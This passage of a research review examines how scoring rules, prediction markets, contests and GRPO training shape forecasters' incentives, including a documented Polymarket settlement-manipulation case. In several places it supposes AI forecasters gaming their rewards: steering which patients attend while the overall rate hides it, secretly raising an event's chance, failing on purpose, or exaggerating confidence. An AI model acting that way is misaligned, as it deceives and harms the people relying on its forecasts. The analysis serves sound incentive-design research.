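Chakraborty and Das assume that Bob votes for what he believes if he doesn't trade. So if he is very unlikely to trade, Alice's price is an honest estimate of the result, although she still votes for the side she has bet on. Under the Brier version, if Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's opinion is yes, she switches to the collusive price once his chance of trading exceeds about 5%. In a later version of the work, *Trading On A Rigged Game*, they point out that a software engineer who trades on a product's release date may be able to delay the release. They expect the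 incentive to influence the outcome to be weak where each person has little effect on it.

### The five-minute Bitcoin contract

A 2026 case shows outcome manipulation on a large scale. On February 12, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price rises over a five-minute window. A trader can buy the contract cheaply, then buy Bitcoin in the last seconds to push its price above its starting level. The price only has to stay there until the contract settles.

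*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) looked for such pushes on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the launch, net order flow in the final ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The rise was about 3.9 times as large in windows where the contract was priced near even, when a push is most likely to decide the result. In those windows, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, which would be surprising if the late orders had reflected real news about Bitcoin.

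Dai and colleagues then classed the 10% of windows with the most unusual late order flow, about 1,600 in all, as manipulated. When late orders in these windows went against a side that the market had given at least a 90% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% for such sides in normal windows. The researchers identified 821 of roughly 243,000 wallets as likely manipulators'. Over two months, these wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and broke even in the others, while ordinary retail traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated windows.

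Dai and colleagues picked out the wallets by their profits, so some of the 821 may have been lucky, and a sudden burst of genuine trading could put a window in the top tenth without any manipulation. Polymarket's rule change provides better evidence. In August 2026, it began to settle the contract on an average price, soon taken over the final 60 seconds, so that a ten-second push moves the settlement price only a sixth as much. The unusual order flow largely disappeared. A group of 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows during the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in an equally long period after it. Any group chosen for past winnings would probably earn less later, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

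Polymarket's traders have no collective stake in the price of Bitcoin, since their gains and losses cancel. This did not protect the people who took the other side of the manipulators' bets, because they had agreed a price without knowing about the coming push. They were like the rival in the earlier example who still reports 0.3 after someone has secretly raised the chance to 0.9. The remedy reduced each trader's influence on the outcome but left the stake per share unchanged. A longer window also reduced that influence. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract settled by the same rule, but late order flow rose by only about 7% and had no detectable effect on the price.

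### When the price moves the event

Price manipulation would matter less if other traders quickly corrected it. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) tested this on Manifold, a site whose users bet mostly for charity and reputation. In each of 817 markets, the researchers chose at random whether to raise the price by five percentage points, lower it by five, or make no bet. Prices partly returned to their old level, most quickly in the first week, but a difference was still visible after 60 days. The effect faded more in markets that had many traders or a counterpart on another site. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that a rich trader with a mistaken view could shift the price temporarily, and for longer when other traders followed the price instead of their own information.

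A trader might accept a loss on such trades if it stands to gain from a decision based on the price. Chen, Gao and colleagues study this problem in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*. If the price affects the event itself, the trade can be profitable even without that outside gain.

Suppose a logarithmic market on the bank run from the first section opens at 10%, and depositors react to its last price. Both 10% and 90% are fixed points, meaning that either price would be accurate if the market closed there. A trader who raises the price to 90% makes a run 90% likely and expects to earn 1.76b if nobody else trades. The next trader can expect to earn the same amount, at the first trader's expense, by moving the price back to 10%. The probability of a run therefore depends on who trades last.

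No trader could do this if each had only a small effect on the price. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that in a simplified market of small traders, forecasts end up close to a fixed point. All traders submit one forecast at the same time, and the market's forecast is an average in which each trader's weight w represents its share of the capital. The event's chance is f of that average. Each trader receives a proper score for its own forecast. In equilibrium, the difference between a trader's forecast and the event's resulting chance is at most

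w × influence × stake / curvature.

This is the earlier error bound for a single forecaster, multiplied by the trader's weight. If 100 equally weighted traders share an influence of 0.2, the error bound under the Brier score for a yes-or-no question falls from 10 percentage points to 0.1 percentage points, for each trader's forecast and for the market's.

The result requires every trader to be small. If one trader has most of the capital, its forecast can be wrong and pull the market's forecast with it, while the small traders still predict the resulting chance accurately. Anyone who wants to know the chance of the event should then read the small traders' forecasts instead of the market price. (If everybody did so, the event would presumably respond to those forecasts instead, and the model would no longer apply.)

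Oesterheld and colleagues also assume that all traders know f and that the market is in an equilibrium where nobody chooses forecasts at random. They do not prove that such an equilibrium exists, and they leave repeated trading and private information to future work. Their model omits the previous price's score, which a real market scoring rule would subtract. This omission matters when a trader can influence the event, because the trader's forecast then changes the expected score of the previous price too, but they treat it as making no difference. Subtracting that score replaces the trader's stake in the formula with the difference between the trader's stake and that of the previous price. For any given previous price strictly between 0 and 1, the error still shrinks in proportion to the trader's weight, so the main conclusion still holds.

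We can know that a market will settle close to a fixed point without knowing which one. In the bank-run example, a market of very many small traders could settle near 10%, 60% or 90%, and no single trader could profitably move it from one to another.

A small weight also limits only a trader's influence through the market's forecast. A bank's treasurer with a ten-dollar bet may still be able to cause a run by other means, and the Bitcoin manipulators acted on a different exchange. If a developer ran a thousand copies of one AI model and trained them to maximise their total profit, the copies would act as a single trader with their combined weight rather than as a thousand small traders.

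## Do skill scores, rankings and normalised rewards remove it?

Wagering mechanisms and market scoring rules pay a forecaster the difference between two scores. Meteorologists, contest organisers and AI developers often divide that difference by another number or keep only the forecasters' ranking. Either step can give forecasters a reason to report dishonestly, even when nobody can affect the event.

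### Skill scores

A skill score expresses a forecaster's improvement over a baseline forecast as a proportion of the improvement that a perfect forecast would achieve (Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*):

skill = (forecaster's score − baseline's score) / (perfect score − baseline's score).

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, one who does no better than the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative score. In weather forecasting the baseline is usually the historical record. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of a smoothed record of past 4 July temperatures in Seattle.

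The numerator is the difference analysed in earlier sections. The denominator causes the problem because it depends on the outcome. A perfect forecast has a Brier score of 0, so the denominator is the baseline's squared error. With a baseline of 0.1, this is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. An error of a given size therefore lowers the forecaster's skill score 81 times as much if the event does not happen as it does if the event happens.

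Suppose the forecaster also believes that the chance is 0.1. Its expected skill for reporting p is

1 − [0.1 × (1 − p)²/0.81 + 0.9 × p²/0.01],

which is highest at p = 1/730, or about 0.0014. An honest report matches the baseline and earns 0. A report of 0.0014 earns 0.877 on average, because the forecaster gets almost full marks in the 90% of cases where nothing happens and loses only about 0.23 in the rest.

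The same calculation works for any proper score. If the scorer divides by c₁ when the event happens and by c₀ when it does not, the forecaster does best by reporting the true odds multiplied by c₀/c₁. Here the true odds are 1 to 9 and c₀/c₁ is 1/81, so the best report is odds of 1 to 729. Reporting the true odds is best only if the two divisors are equal, as they are for a Brier baseline of 0.5.

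In this example the forecaster and the baseline have the same information. With plain subtraction, honesty would be the forecaster's only best report.

Scorers usually reduce the problem by pooling many forecasts. They add up the improvements and divide once by the total possible improvement, so no single outcome changes the denominator much. The table shows the best report when every event independently has a 10% chance and the baseline is fixed at 10%.

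| Forecasts pooled | Best report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0014 |
| 10 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 | 0.099 |

The meteorologist Allan Murphy compared the two versions in *Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts* (1973). Both are improper and encourage hedging, or reporting something other than one's belief to get a better score. The individual version can encourage a lot of hedging, while the pooled version generally encourages only a little, and Murphy judged the pooled version approximately strictly proper for 100 or more forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery accept this result but conclude that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. They reject a 2004 claim that the Brier skill score is proper, arguing that the claim relies on unjustified approximations.

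Pooling helps only to the extent that the events are independent. If 100 questions all depend on one election and resolve the same way, the denominator is again either very large or very small, and the best report returns to 0.0014.

### Influence under a skill score

With enough independent forecasts, honesty is nearly optimal, so we can assume the forecaster is honest. How much it would gain by influencing events depends on the baseline.

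Consider a system that predicts which of 1,000 patients will miss their appointments, and suppose that it also controls the reminders. Each patient has a 30% chance of missing the appointment. The table gives the honest forecaster's average Brier score and its skill against two baselines, a fixed 30% and the proportion of patients who actually missed their appointments. (The figures ignore small effects of chance.)

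| What the system brings about | Brier score | Skill against a fixed 30% | Skill against the sample's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Every chance falls to 10% | −0.09 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Half rise to 40%, half fall to 20% | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 300 surely miss, 700 surely attend | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All surely attend | 0 | 1 | undefined (0/0) |

Dividing by a fixed baseline's score strengthens the incentive to influence outcomes. If every event has chance q and the baseline is b, an honest forecaster's skill score is (q − b)² divided by q(1 − q) + (q − b)². This equals 1 whenever the events are certain, however close the baseline was. A forecaster who prevents an event with a 1% chance and a 1% baseline earns only 0.0001 under the plain Brier difference, but one who prevents all such events earns the maximum of 1 under a pooled skill score.

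Using the sample's own rate as the baseline works differently, because that rate moves when the forecaster changes every patient's chance together. Making all the patients more reliable, or all of them less reliable, therefore doesn't raise the score. The forecaster can raise it by making patients differ from each other in ways it knows about. For an honest forecaster, this skill score is the variance of the true chances across patients divided by q̄(1 − q̄), where q̄ is their average. It is 0 when all the patients have the same chance and 1 when the forecaster knows each patient's outcome in advance.

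So the system could get a perfect score by sending no reminders to 300 patients and repeated reminders to the other 700, if that determined who came. The overall rate would stay at 30%, so a manager who watched only the total would see no change. A sample baseline removes the incentive to change the average, but the system still has an incentive to influence which patients come.

### Paying only the winner

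Contest organisers often rank forecasters by a proper score and give a prize only to those at the top. A forecaster should then maximise its chance of winning a prize rather than its average score.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, illustrate the problem with two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so it gives itself a 20% chance of winning. If it reports anything above 90% instead, it wins whenever the event happens, so it gives itself an 80% chance. The second forecaster then has the same reason to report an even higher number.

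In a 2007 model by Lichtendahl and Winkler, which Witkowski and colleagues summarise, each of two forecasters receives a mixture of their own proper score and a bonus for beating the other. Forecasters who care about the bonus typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

Real contestants do this too. In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won a contest to predict the results of an American college basketball tournament, held by Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning contests. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Contestants who do this spend effort on predicting other forecasters instead of the event.

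Exaggeration doesn't always harm the organiser. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and others in which the simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones, because honest forecasters all rely on the same public information. But in practice some other methods of combining forecasts are more accurate than the simple average, and those methods can use honest reports.

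A prize for first place also makes forecasters care more about the outcome. Suppose two forecasters report 0.90 and 0.91. Under the plain Brier difference, their stakes in the outcome are −0.02 and 0.02. Under a winner-takes-all prize worth 1, the second forecaster wins if the event happens and the first wins otherwise, so their stakes are −1 and 1. Near-agreement no longer keeps the stakes small, because the prize doesn't depend on the size of the disagreement. In a contest with many questions, the stake in each one is smaller because a single outcome seldom decides the ranking, but it could be large near the end of a close contest.

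Witkowski and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for choosing the winner can make honesty strictly optimal. For one yes-or-no event, given the other forecasters' reports, a report has four possible results: the forecaster wins whether or not the event happens, wins in neither case, wins only if it happens, or wins only if it doesn't. There are infinitely many possible reports, so many of them must lead to the same result and give the same chance of winning.

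Their solution is a lottery. Each of n forecasters receives a proper score between 0 and 1, and its chance of winning the prize is

(1/n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others).

These chances are never negative and always add up to 1. A forecaster's report affects only its own score, so it maximises its chance of winning by maximising its expected score, and honest reporting is again optimal. This holds even if the forecaster would change its mind on seeing the other reports, and whatever its attitude to risk.

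In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, adding 1 to the Brier score puts it in the required range. When both forecasters report honestly, the first has a 48.5% chance of winning if the event happens and a 58.5% chance if it doesn't. Given its belief of 0.8, its overall chance is 50.5%. Reporting 0.95 instead would reduce this to 49.4%.

The lottery turns the zero-sum joint score into probabilities, so the earlier results about influence apply to it. Equally informed, honest forecasters each win with probability 1/n, however likely the event is. In the lottery, the two forecasters above have stakes of −0.1 and 0.1 instead of −1 and 1.

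Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores would also give chances that add up to 1, but it would have the same fault as the skill score. The sum is smaller when an unlikely event happens, so the forecaster would give that case too much weight. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.1, facing an honest rival with the same belief, would do best to report about 0.21.

The lottery's drawback is that luck decides most of the result. With two forecasters, one who is only slightly better wins only slightly more than half the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove (under mild technical conditions) that, for one event and two forecasters, no other incentive-compatible mechanism picks the more accurate forecaster more often. With many events, an organiser can run one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The best forecaster's chance of winning then approaches 1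 as the number of events grows. This version gives forecasters an incentive to report honestly only if the result of one event would not change their beliefs about the others.

### What AI leaderboards measure

Current leaderboards for AI forecasters mix absolute and relative measures. Ye and colleagues tested their trained agent on two benchmarks. On FutureX, they report accuracy and the Brier score, two absolute measures that reward predictable outcomes. On Forecast-Dojo, they also report a relative measure, the agent's log score minus the crowd's. The agent trailed the crowd by 0.399 per forecast, so it typically gave the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability that the crowd did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger general model, trailed by 0.364.

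Scoring an agent by its gain over the crowd keeps honesty optimal, because the gain is a plain difference between two scores. But a crowd forecast recorded on the same day as the agent's can't respond to what the agent does later, so it affects the incentive to influence the outcome in the same way as any fixed baseline.

Metaculus' Peer and head-to-head scores are also plain differences. But all these measures usually appear in a ranked table, and first place brings more publicity than the points alone would. A developer who wants to be first has the same incentive as Landgraf, even if the measure is strictly proper. Averaging over hundreds of independent questions weakens that incentive, because exaggeration lowers the average score and luck matters less.

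### Training a model against its own answers

AI developers also use relative scores inside training, usually for reasons unrelated to influence. The common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It has four steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times. The answers differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
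2. A formula scores each answer. For forecasts, this is typically the Brier or log score.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.
4. The model becomes more likely to give answers with positive results and less likely to give answers with negative ones.

Subtracting the average does no harm to honesty. Ye and colleagues prove that if the reports don't affect the outcome, it only multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of answers. (The factor arises because each answer's own score is part of the average, as in the weighted-score wagering mechanism.)

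Dividing by the standard deviation, however, can encourage exaggerated forecasts. Suppose the true chance is 0.7 and the model gives two answers, 0.7 and 0.8. If the event happens, their Brier scores are −0.09 and −0.04, so the answer of 0.8 is 0.025 above their average. If it doesn't happen, the scores are −0.49 and −0.64, so the answer of 0.8 is 0.075 below. Its expected reward is 0.7 × 0.025 − 0.3 × 0.075 = −0.005, so training correctly discourages it. But the standard deviations in the two cases are also 0.025 and 0.075, so after division the answer of 0.8 gets +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. Its expected reward becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training now encourages the exaggeration.

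*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers, the division preserves only which one scored higher, not by how much. Training then becomes a winner-takes-all contest between the model's own answers, which rewards exaggeration in the same way as a contest between people. The choice of scoring rule also stops mattering. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper rules as rewards, some most sensitive to low probabilities and one to forecasts near 0.5. For a yes-or-no question, all five rank two answers in the same order, so after division they would all give the same training signal.

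Ye and colleagues show that, for large groups, the division has the same effect as the divisor in a skill score. The model learns to report the true odds multiplied by σ₀/σ₁, where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the scores when the event happens and when it doesn't. If the answers cluster around p, this ratio is about p/(1 − p) for any smooth, strictly proper rule. So if the true chance is 0.7 and the answers are near 0.7, the model learns to report 0.84. Once the answers have moved to 0.84, it learns to report 0.93, and so on towards certainty. If the true chance is below one half, the answers drift towards zero.

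In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this drift in experiments. They first simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, where each category had its own hidden chance of a "yes", and used the log score as the reward to train a minimal model that could answer with any whole percentage from 1 to 99. Under standard GRPO, the model learned to answer 1% for every category with a chance below one half and 99% for every category with a chance above it.

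They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on a real biology task, predicting whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. They tested it on genes it hadn't seen in training. The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the outcomes occurred.

| Training method | Simulated questions | Gene experiments |
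|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO, which subtracts the average of the other answers | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO, which subtracts a learned estimate of the score | 0.005 | 0.038 |

The simulated figure for standard GRPO is close to the roughly 0.24 that a complete drift to the extremes would produce. All four methods were almost equally good at identifying the more likely answer, with accuracies of 75% on the simulated questions and 67% or 68% on the genes. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the problem.

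The same thing happens with forecasts of world events. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions with news headlines, in chronological order, using the Brier score as the reward. Under standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Extreme forecasts can be correct, but this model gave zero probability to events described in its reasoning as only very unlikely. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%.

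Dropping the division caused a different fault, in which some answers switched between English and Chinese or broke off into gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added 100,000 computer-generated questions and penalties for such text, which made both faults rarer but did not eliminate them. On 1,265 later questions, the version without the division had an average squared error of 0.192 and a calibration error of 0.054, compared with 0.202 and 0.093 for OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, and 0.151 and 0.043 for Polymarket's prices.

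Ye and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison on forecasting questions, because their paired runs differed only in the division. They tested both the Brier and the log score as rewards. With each reward, the division made both scores progressively worse, mainly because of poor calibration, while accuracy hardly changed. Their model became too confident, but they note that on questions with three or more answers the division could also make a forecaster too cautious or shift probability from one answer to another.

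Removing the division may not be enough. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate a team's chance of winning during American football games. Rewarding the model by the actual result of each game failed. They attribute this to a single result being a very noisy sign of the true chance, and to training on the final number, which made the model's written reasoning incoherent. They replaced the result with the past win rate of teams in the same situation, and stopped the training from changing the reasoning. The model then matched the calibration of the betting market.

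Turtel and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both improved their models with single results as rewards, so noise alone doesn't make this impossible.

Although this wasn't the study's purpose, using the past win rate also means that a forecaster would gain nothing by fixing the match. If the reward compares the forecast with the results of earlier games, the result of the present game doesn't affect it. But the forecaster would also gain nothing by using information that the win-rate records leave out, such as a quarterback's injury if injuries weren't recorded.

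### Whether the group shares an outcome

GRPO subtracts an average of other answers' scores from each answer's score. Like any relative score, this can remove the incentive to influence events only if the trainer scores all the answers on one shared outcome.

In the earlier example, the event has a base chance of 0.3, and announcing a forecast moves the true chance a fifth of the way towards that forecast. The best lie under absolute scoring was 0.233. Suppose the model gives four answers, three of 0.3 and one of 0.233.

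In one arrangement, the developer publishes the dishonest answer, 0.233, and scores all four answers on the outcome. The true chance becomes 0.287, which makes the event slightly more predictable for all four. The honest answers each have an expected Brier score of −0.2047, and the lie has −0.2073. The lie scores below average, so training discourages it.

In the other arrangement, each answer is published in its own copy of a simulated world and scored on the outcome there. The honest answers now have an expected score of −0.2100, because nothing has changed the probability in their worlds. The lie's expected score is still −0.2073, which is above average, so training encourages it.

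When each forecast in a group has its own separate outcome, subtracting the group's average score only makes training less noisy. The expected incentive to influence outcomes is the same as under absolute scoring, except that it is multiplied by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size.

When AI agents learn to predict their own success, each attempt usually has its own outcome. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), for example, a model attempts the same task several times and states its confidence at each step. The expected Brier reward falls as the variance of an attempt's outcome rises, and subtracting the group's average doesn't remove this effect. An agent can therefore raise this part of its reward by making its own failure certain. The method also rewards success directly, which works against this incentive.

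The scoring rule determines how much weight the reward for success needs. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani and colleagues, describes a method that gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts a Brier penalty based on the stated confidence. A model that has a chance s of being right and reports s has an expected reward of s − s(1 − s) = s². This rises with s, so the model never gains by making itself less likely to be right.

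With a log score in place of the Brier score, a model with a 60% chance of being right would expect a reward of 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07. It could get 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the Brier score avoids this problem because it has a lower limit. Even with the Brier score, if a correct answer earned only 0.5, a model with chance s of being right would expect s² − 0.5s, so it would do better by failing on purpose if it had less than an even chance of success.

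A shared outcome does not protect against secret action. Suppose a developer trained four copies of a capable agent on questions that are still open, as in *FutureWorld*. One copy secretly raised an event's chance from 0.3 to 0.9 and reported 0.9, while the other three still reported 0.3. The expected score would be −0.09 for the copy that acted and −0.45 for each of the others, so the copy that acted would be 0.27 above the average. If each copy were in a separate world, the same act would put it only 0.09 above the average, because the others' expected scores would stay at −0.21. The shared outcome triples the reward for influence in this example because the act also makes the uninformed copies' forecasts worse.

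## Can rival forecasters advise a decision honestly?

The contests and training methods in the previous section score every forecast against an outcome. A decision maker who asks for advice often can't do this. A manager who asks how a project would go under each of two developers, and then hires one of them, never learns how it would have gone under the other. Because the manager uses the forecasts to choose a developer, the forecasts also determine which of them can be tested.

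Decision makers still have a good reason to ask for such conditional forecasts. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast can be accurate, because any figure above 70% lowers the chance to 20% and any other figure leaves it at 90%. Under the Brier score, the forecaster does best by announcing exactly 70%. The patient then gets no extra care, and the forecaster's expected score is −0.13.

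The unit could instead ask for two forecasts, one with the extra care and one without. If the forecasts affect the patient only through the choice of treatment, each question has an accurate answer. But an honest forecaster expects a score of only −0.16, because the unit provides the care, which makes the patient's fate harder to predict. A forecaster who accurately reports a 90% chance of death without the care but falsely reports 95% with it expects −0.09. The unit withholds the care because it appears to do harm, and so can check only the accurate forecast.

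### Why a single forecaster steers the choice

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm formalised this decision problem in 2010. In their example, which Hudson reproduces, one action has a 0.5 chance of a good outcome and another has a 0.25 chance. The decision maker follows the max rule, taking whichever action has the better forecast. The forecaster then receives the log score for that action alone.

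If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes the first action and the expected score is log 0.5 = −0.693. Suppose the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for the first action and the true 0.25 for the second. The decision maker takes the second action, and the expected score is

0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 = −0.562.

The lie halves the chance of a good outcome and raises the forecaster's score.

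A forecaster who is accurate about the chosen action earns the honest score G for that action, so it scores best when the decision maker takes the action with the most predictable result. Under the Brier score, its expected score is −0.0475 for an action with a 5% chance of success and −0.16 for one with an 80% chance. The forecaster would therefore steer the decision maker towards the action that will almost certainly fail. It only has to understate the better action's chance of success, which doesn't lower its score because nobody can test a forecast about an action that isn't taken.

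Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule prevents this under the max rule. A rule is symmetric if swapping the labels "good" and "bad" would not change any score. When the outcome is yes-or-no and the score depends only on the chosen action's forecast, the rule must be strictly proper for that action, so G(q), the expected score for honestly forecasting q, is strictly convex. Symmetry makes G(q) equal to G(1 − q), so G is lowest at one half. A forecaster therefore prefers an action with a 0.25 chance of a good outcome to one with a 0.5 chance, although the decision maker prefers the second.

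An asymmetric scoring rule can avoid the conflict. If the forecaster receives the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 for a good outcome, as in the earlier example, it prefers the same action as the decision maker. But the decision maker must then assign a value to every outcome. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) groups the theorem with winner-takes-all contests and performative forecasts because in each case the incentive from a proper score competes with the forecaster's stake in something that depends on its report.

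Subtracting another forecast's score does not automatically make honest advice the best strategy. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) considers a manager who runs a separate market for each of two developers, A and B, and cancels all bets on the one who doesn't get the job. Market prices put A's chance of finishing on time at 60% and B's at 80%. An expert believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert corrects A's price and leaves B's alone, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A, and the expert expects to earn 0.01 under the Brier score, with no loss from the false forecast for B because those bets are cancelled.

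The expert's reward here is already relative, with the previous price as the baseline. G cancels, leaving only the baseline's error, which is 0.01 for A and zero for B. The expert therefore wants the manager to choose whichever action the baseline gets most wrong. Relative scoring removes the incentive to steer a decision only if the baseline is equally accurate about every action.

### Choosing at random

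Chen and colleagues showed how to make honesty strictly optimal for every action. The decision maker looks at the forecasts and then draws an action at random, giving each one some chance. If it draws an action that had probability d, it divides the score by d. An action with a small chance of selection counts for a great deal when it comes up, and the two effects cancel:

d × (score ÷ d) = score.

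The forecaster's expected reward is then the sum of its expected scores for all the actions, however likely each action is to be chosen. In the example with chances of 0.5 and 0.25, an honest forecaster expects a Brier score of −0.25 − 0.1875 = −0.4375. Reporting 0.2 for the first action still makes the second more likely, but it no longer helps the forecaster, because the misreport lowers the expected score by 0.09, to −0.5275. Chen and colleagues prove that such a market gives a risk-neutral expert the same expected rewards as a set of ordinary prediction markets, one for each action. As in those markets, honesty is best only for an expert who ignores how a trade affects the expert's later profits.

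This removes the forecaster's stake in which action is chosen but leaves G in place for each action. The forecaster would still gain if it could make an action's result more predictable by some other means.

For honesty to be strictly optimal for both forecasters, the decision maker must give every action some chance of being chosen, however bad it looks. Suppose the decision maker would never take a certain action, and two forecasters disagree only about that action. If both are honest, their different reports about it can't affect what either expects to earn. One of them must expect to earn no more than the other, and that forecaster could copy the other's report without loss, so honesty is not strictly optimal for both.

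A decision maker that randomises will sometimes take an action it knows to be worse, and the less often it does so, the more it may have to pay forecasters when it does. Chen and colleagues show that the worst-case loss has no limit if any action's probability can come arbitrarily close to zero. A fixed budget therefore sets a minimum probability for each action. If an accurate forecast of one action could earn $1,000 before being divided by that action's probability, and the budget is $50,000, each action needs a chance of at least 2%. With 20 actions, the decision maker would take an inferior one at least 38% of the time, and with more than 50, no rule would fit the budget.

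The payment risk is easier to deal with than the bad decisions. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance mechanism that moves that risk from the market's creator to a third party. But somebody still has to carry out the bad decisions. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager's promise to hire the slower developer now and then is not credible, and a forecaster who doubts the promise again has an incentive to lie.

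Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that training an AI system this way takes a lot of data. An action with a probability of 0.001 comes up about once in a thousand decisions, and its score is then multiplied by a thousand. The remedy also addresses only the stake in the decision that the scoring creates. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* notes that it isn't available if the forecaster cares about the decision for other reasons.

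Forecasters' uncertainty about each other can sometimes replace the random draw. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), people report at the same time without knowing what the others will say. Each person therefore considers every decision possible, so each forecast has some chance of being tested even though the decision maker follows a fixed rule. Under certain technical conditions, honesty is again strictly optimal. This doesn't work when forecasters share all their information and can predict each other's reports, which is the case Hudson's theorem covers.

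### Believing the more favourable forecast

Hudson's mechanism lets the decision maker take the best action every time. It needs at least two forecasters, who in the theorem all know the true chances for every action. Each reports a forecast for each action without seeing the others' reports. The mechanism then has two parts:

- **The decision rule.** For each action, the decision maker believes whichever forecast is more favourable, and takes the action that looks best on that basis.
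- **The reward.** Each forecaster receives the zero-sum joint score for the chosen action, which is its own score minus the average score of its rivals. Forecasts for the other actions don't count.

Hudson proves that this combination is quasi-strictly proper. This means that honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, and that every equilibrium leads to the action the decision maker would choose if it knew the truth. It also means that, for any given choice of action, a forecaster loses by misreporting its forecast for that action and can't gain by misreporting its forecasts for the others. The property is only "quasi" strict because forecasters have no strict incentive to be honest about rejected actions.

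The table applies the Brier score to Othman and Sandholm's example. It compares a forecaster who works alone under absolute scoring with one who faces an honest rival.

| Report for action 1 (truth 0.5) | Report for action 2 (truth 0.25) | Alone: action taken | Alone: expected score | With honest rival: action taken | With honest rival: expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.25 | 1 | 0 |
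| 0.2 | 0.25 | 2 | −0.1875 | 1 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 2 | −0.31 | 2 | −0.1225 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.25 | 1 | 0 |

The second row contains the lie that improves a forecaster's score under absolute scoring. It fails against a rival who reports 0.5 for the first action, because the decision maker believes the rival and takes that action. This tests the false forecast, which loses by 0.3² = 0.09. In the third row, the forecaster gets the second action chosen only by overstating its chance as 0.6, and it loses by 0.35² = 0.1225 to a rival who reported 0.25.

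The proof shows that no equilibrium can contain a lie that changes the decision:

1. **Everyone expects zero.** In any equilibrium, the zero-sum joint score gives every forecaster an expected reward of zero, for the reasons given earlier.
2. **No action looks better than the best action really is.** Suppose one did. The decision maker would then take an action whose chance somebody had overstated. Another forecaster could report the truth about that action without changing the choice, since the decision maker goes by the more favourable report. The honest forecaster would expect a positive score, which contradicts the first step.
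3. **Nobody understates the best action.** Suppose somebody did. Another forecaster could report the truth about it, and by the second step no other action would look better. The decision maker would take the best action, and the honest forecaster would again expect a positive score.
4. **The decision maker takes the best action.** All the forecasts for it are accurate, and no forecast for any other action is more favourable.

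The cancellation of G makes forecasters indifferent between actions, but does not by itself guarantee a good decision. Because the decision maker believes the more favourable forecast, any single forecaster can get a good action tried, and is rewarded for doing so if a rival has understated that action. If the decision maker believed the less favourable forecast instead, both forecasters could falsely report that the first action was certain to fail, and neither could make it look better than the second by changing only its own report. Each would expect a score of zero, and the false reports could go untested.

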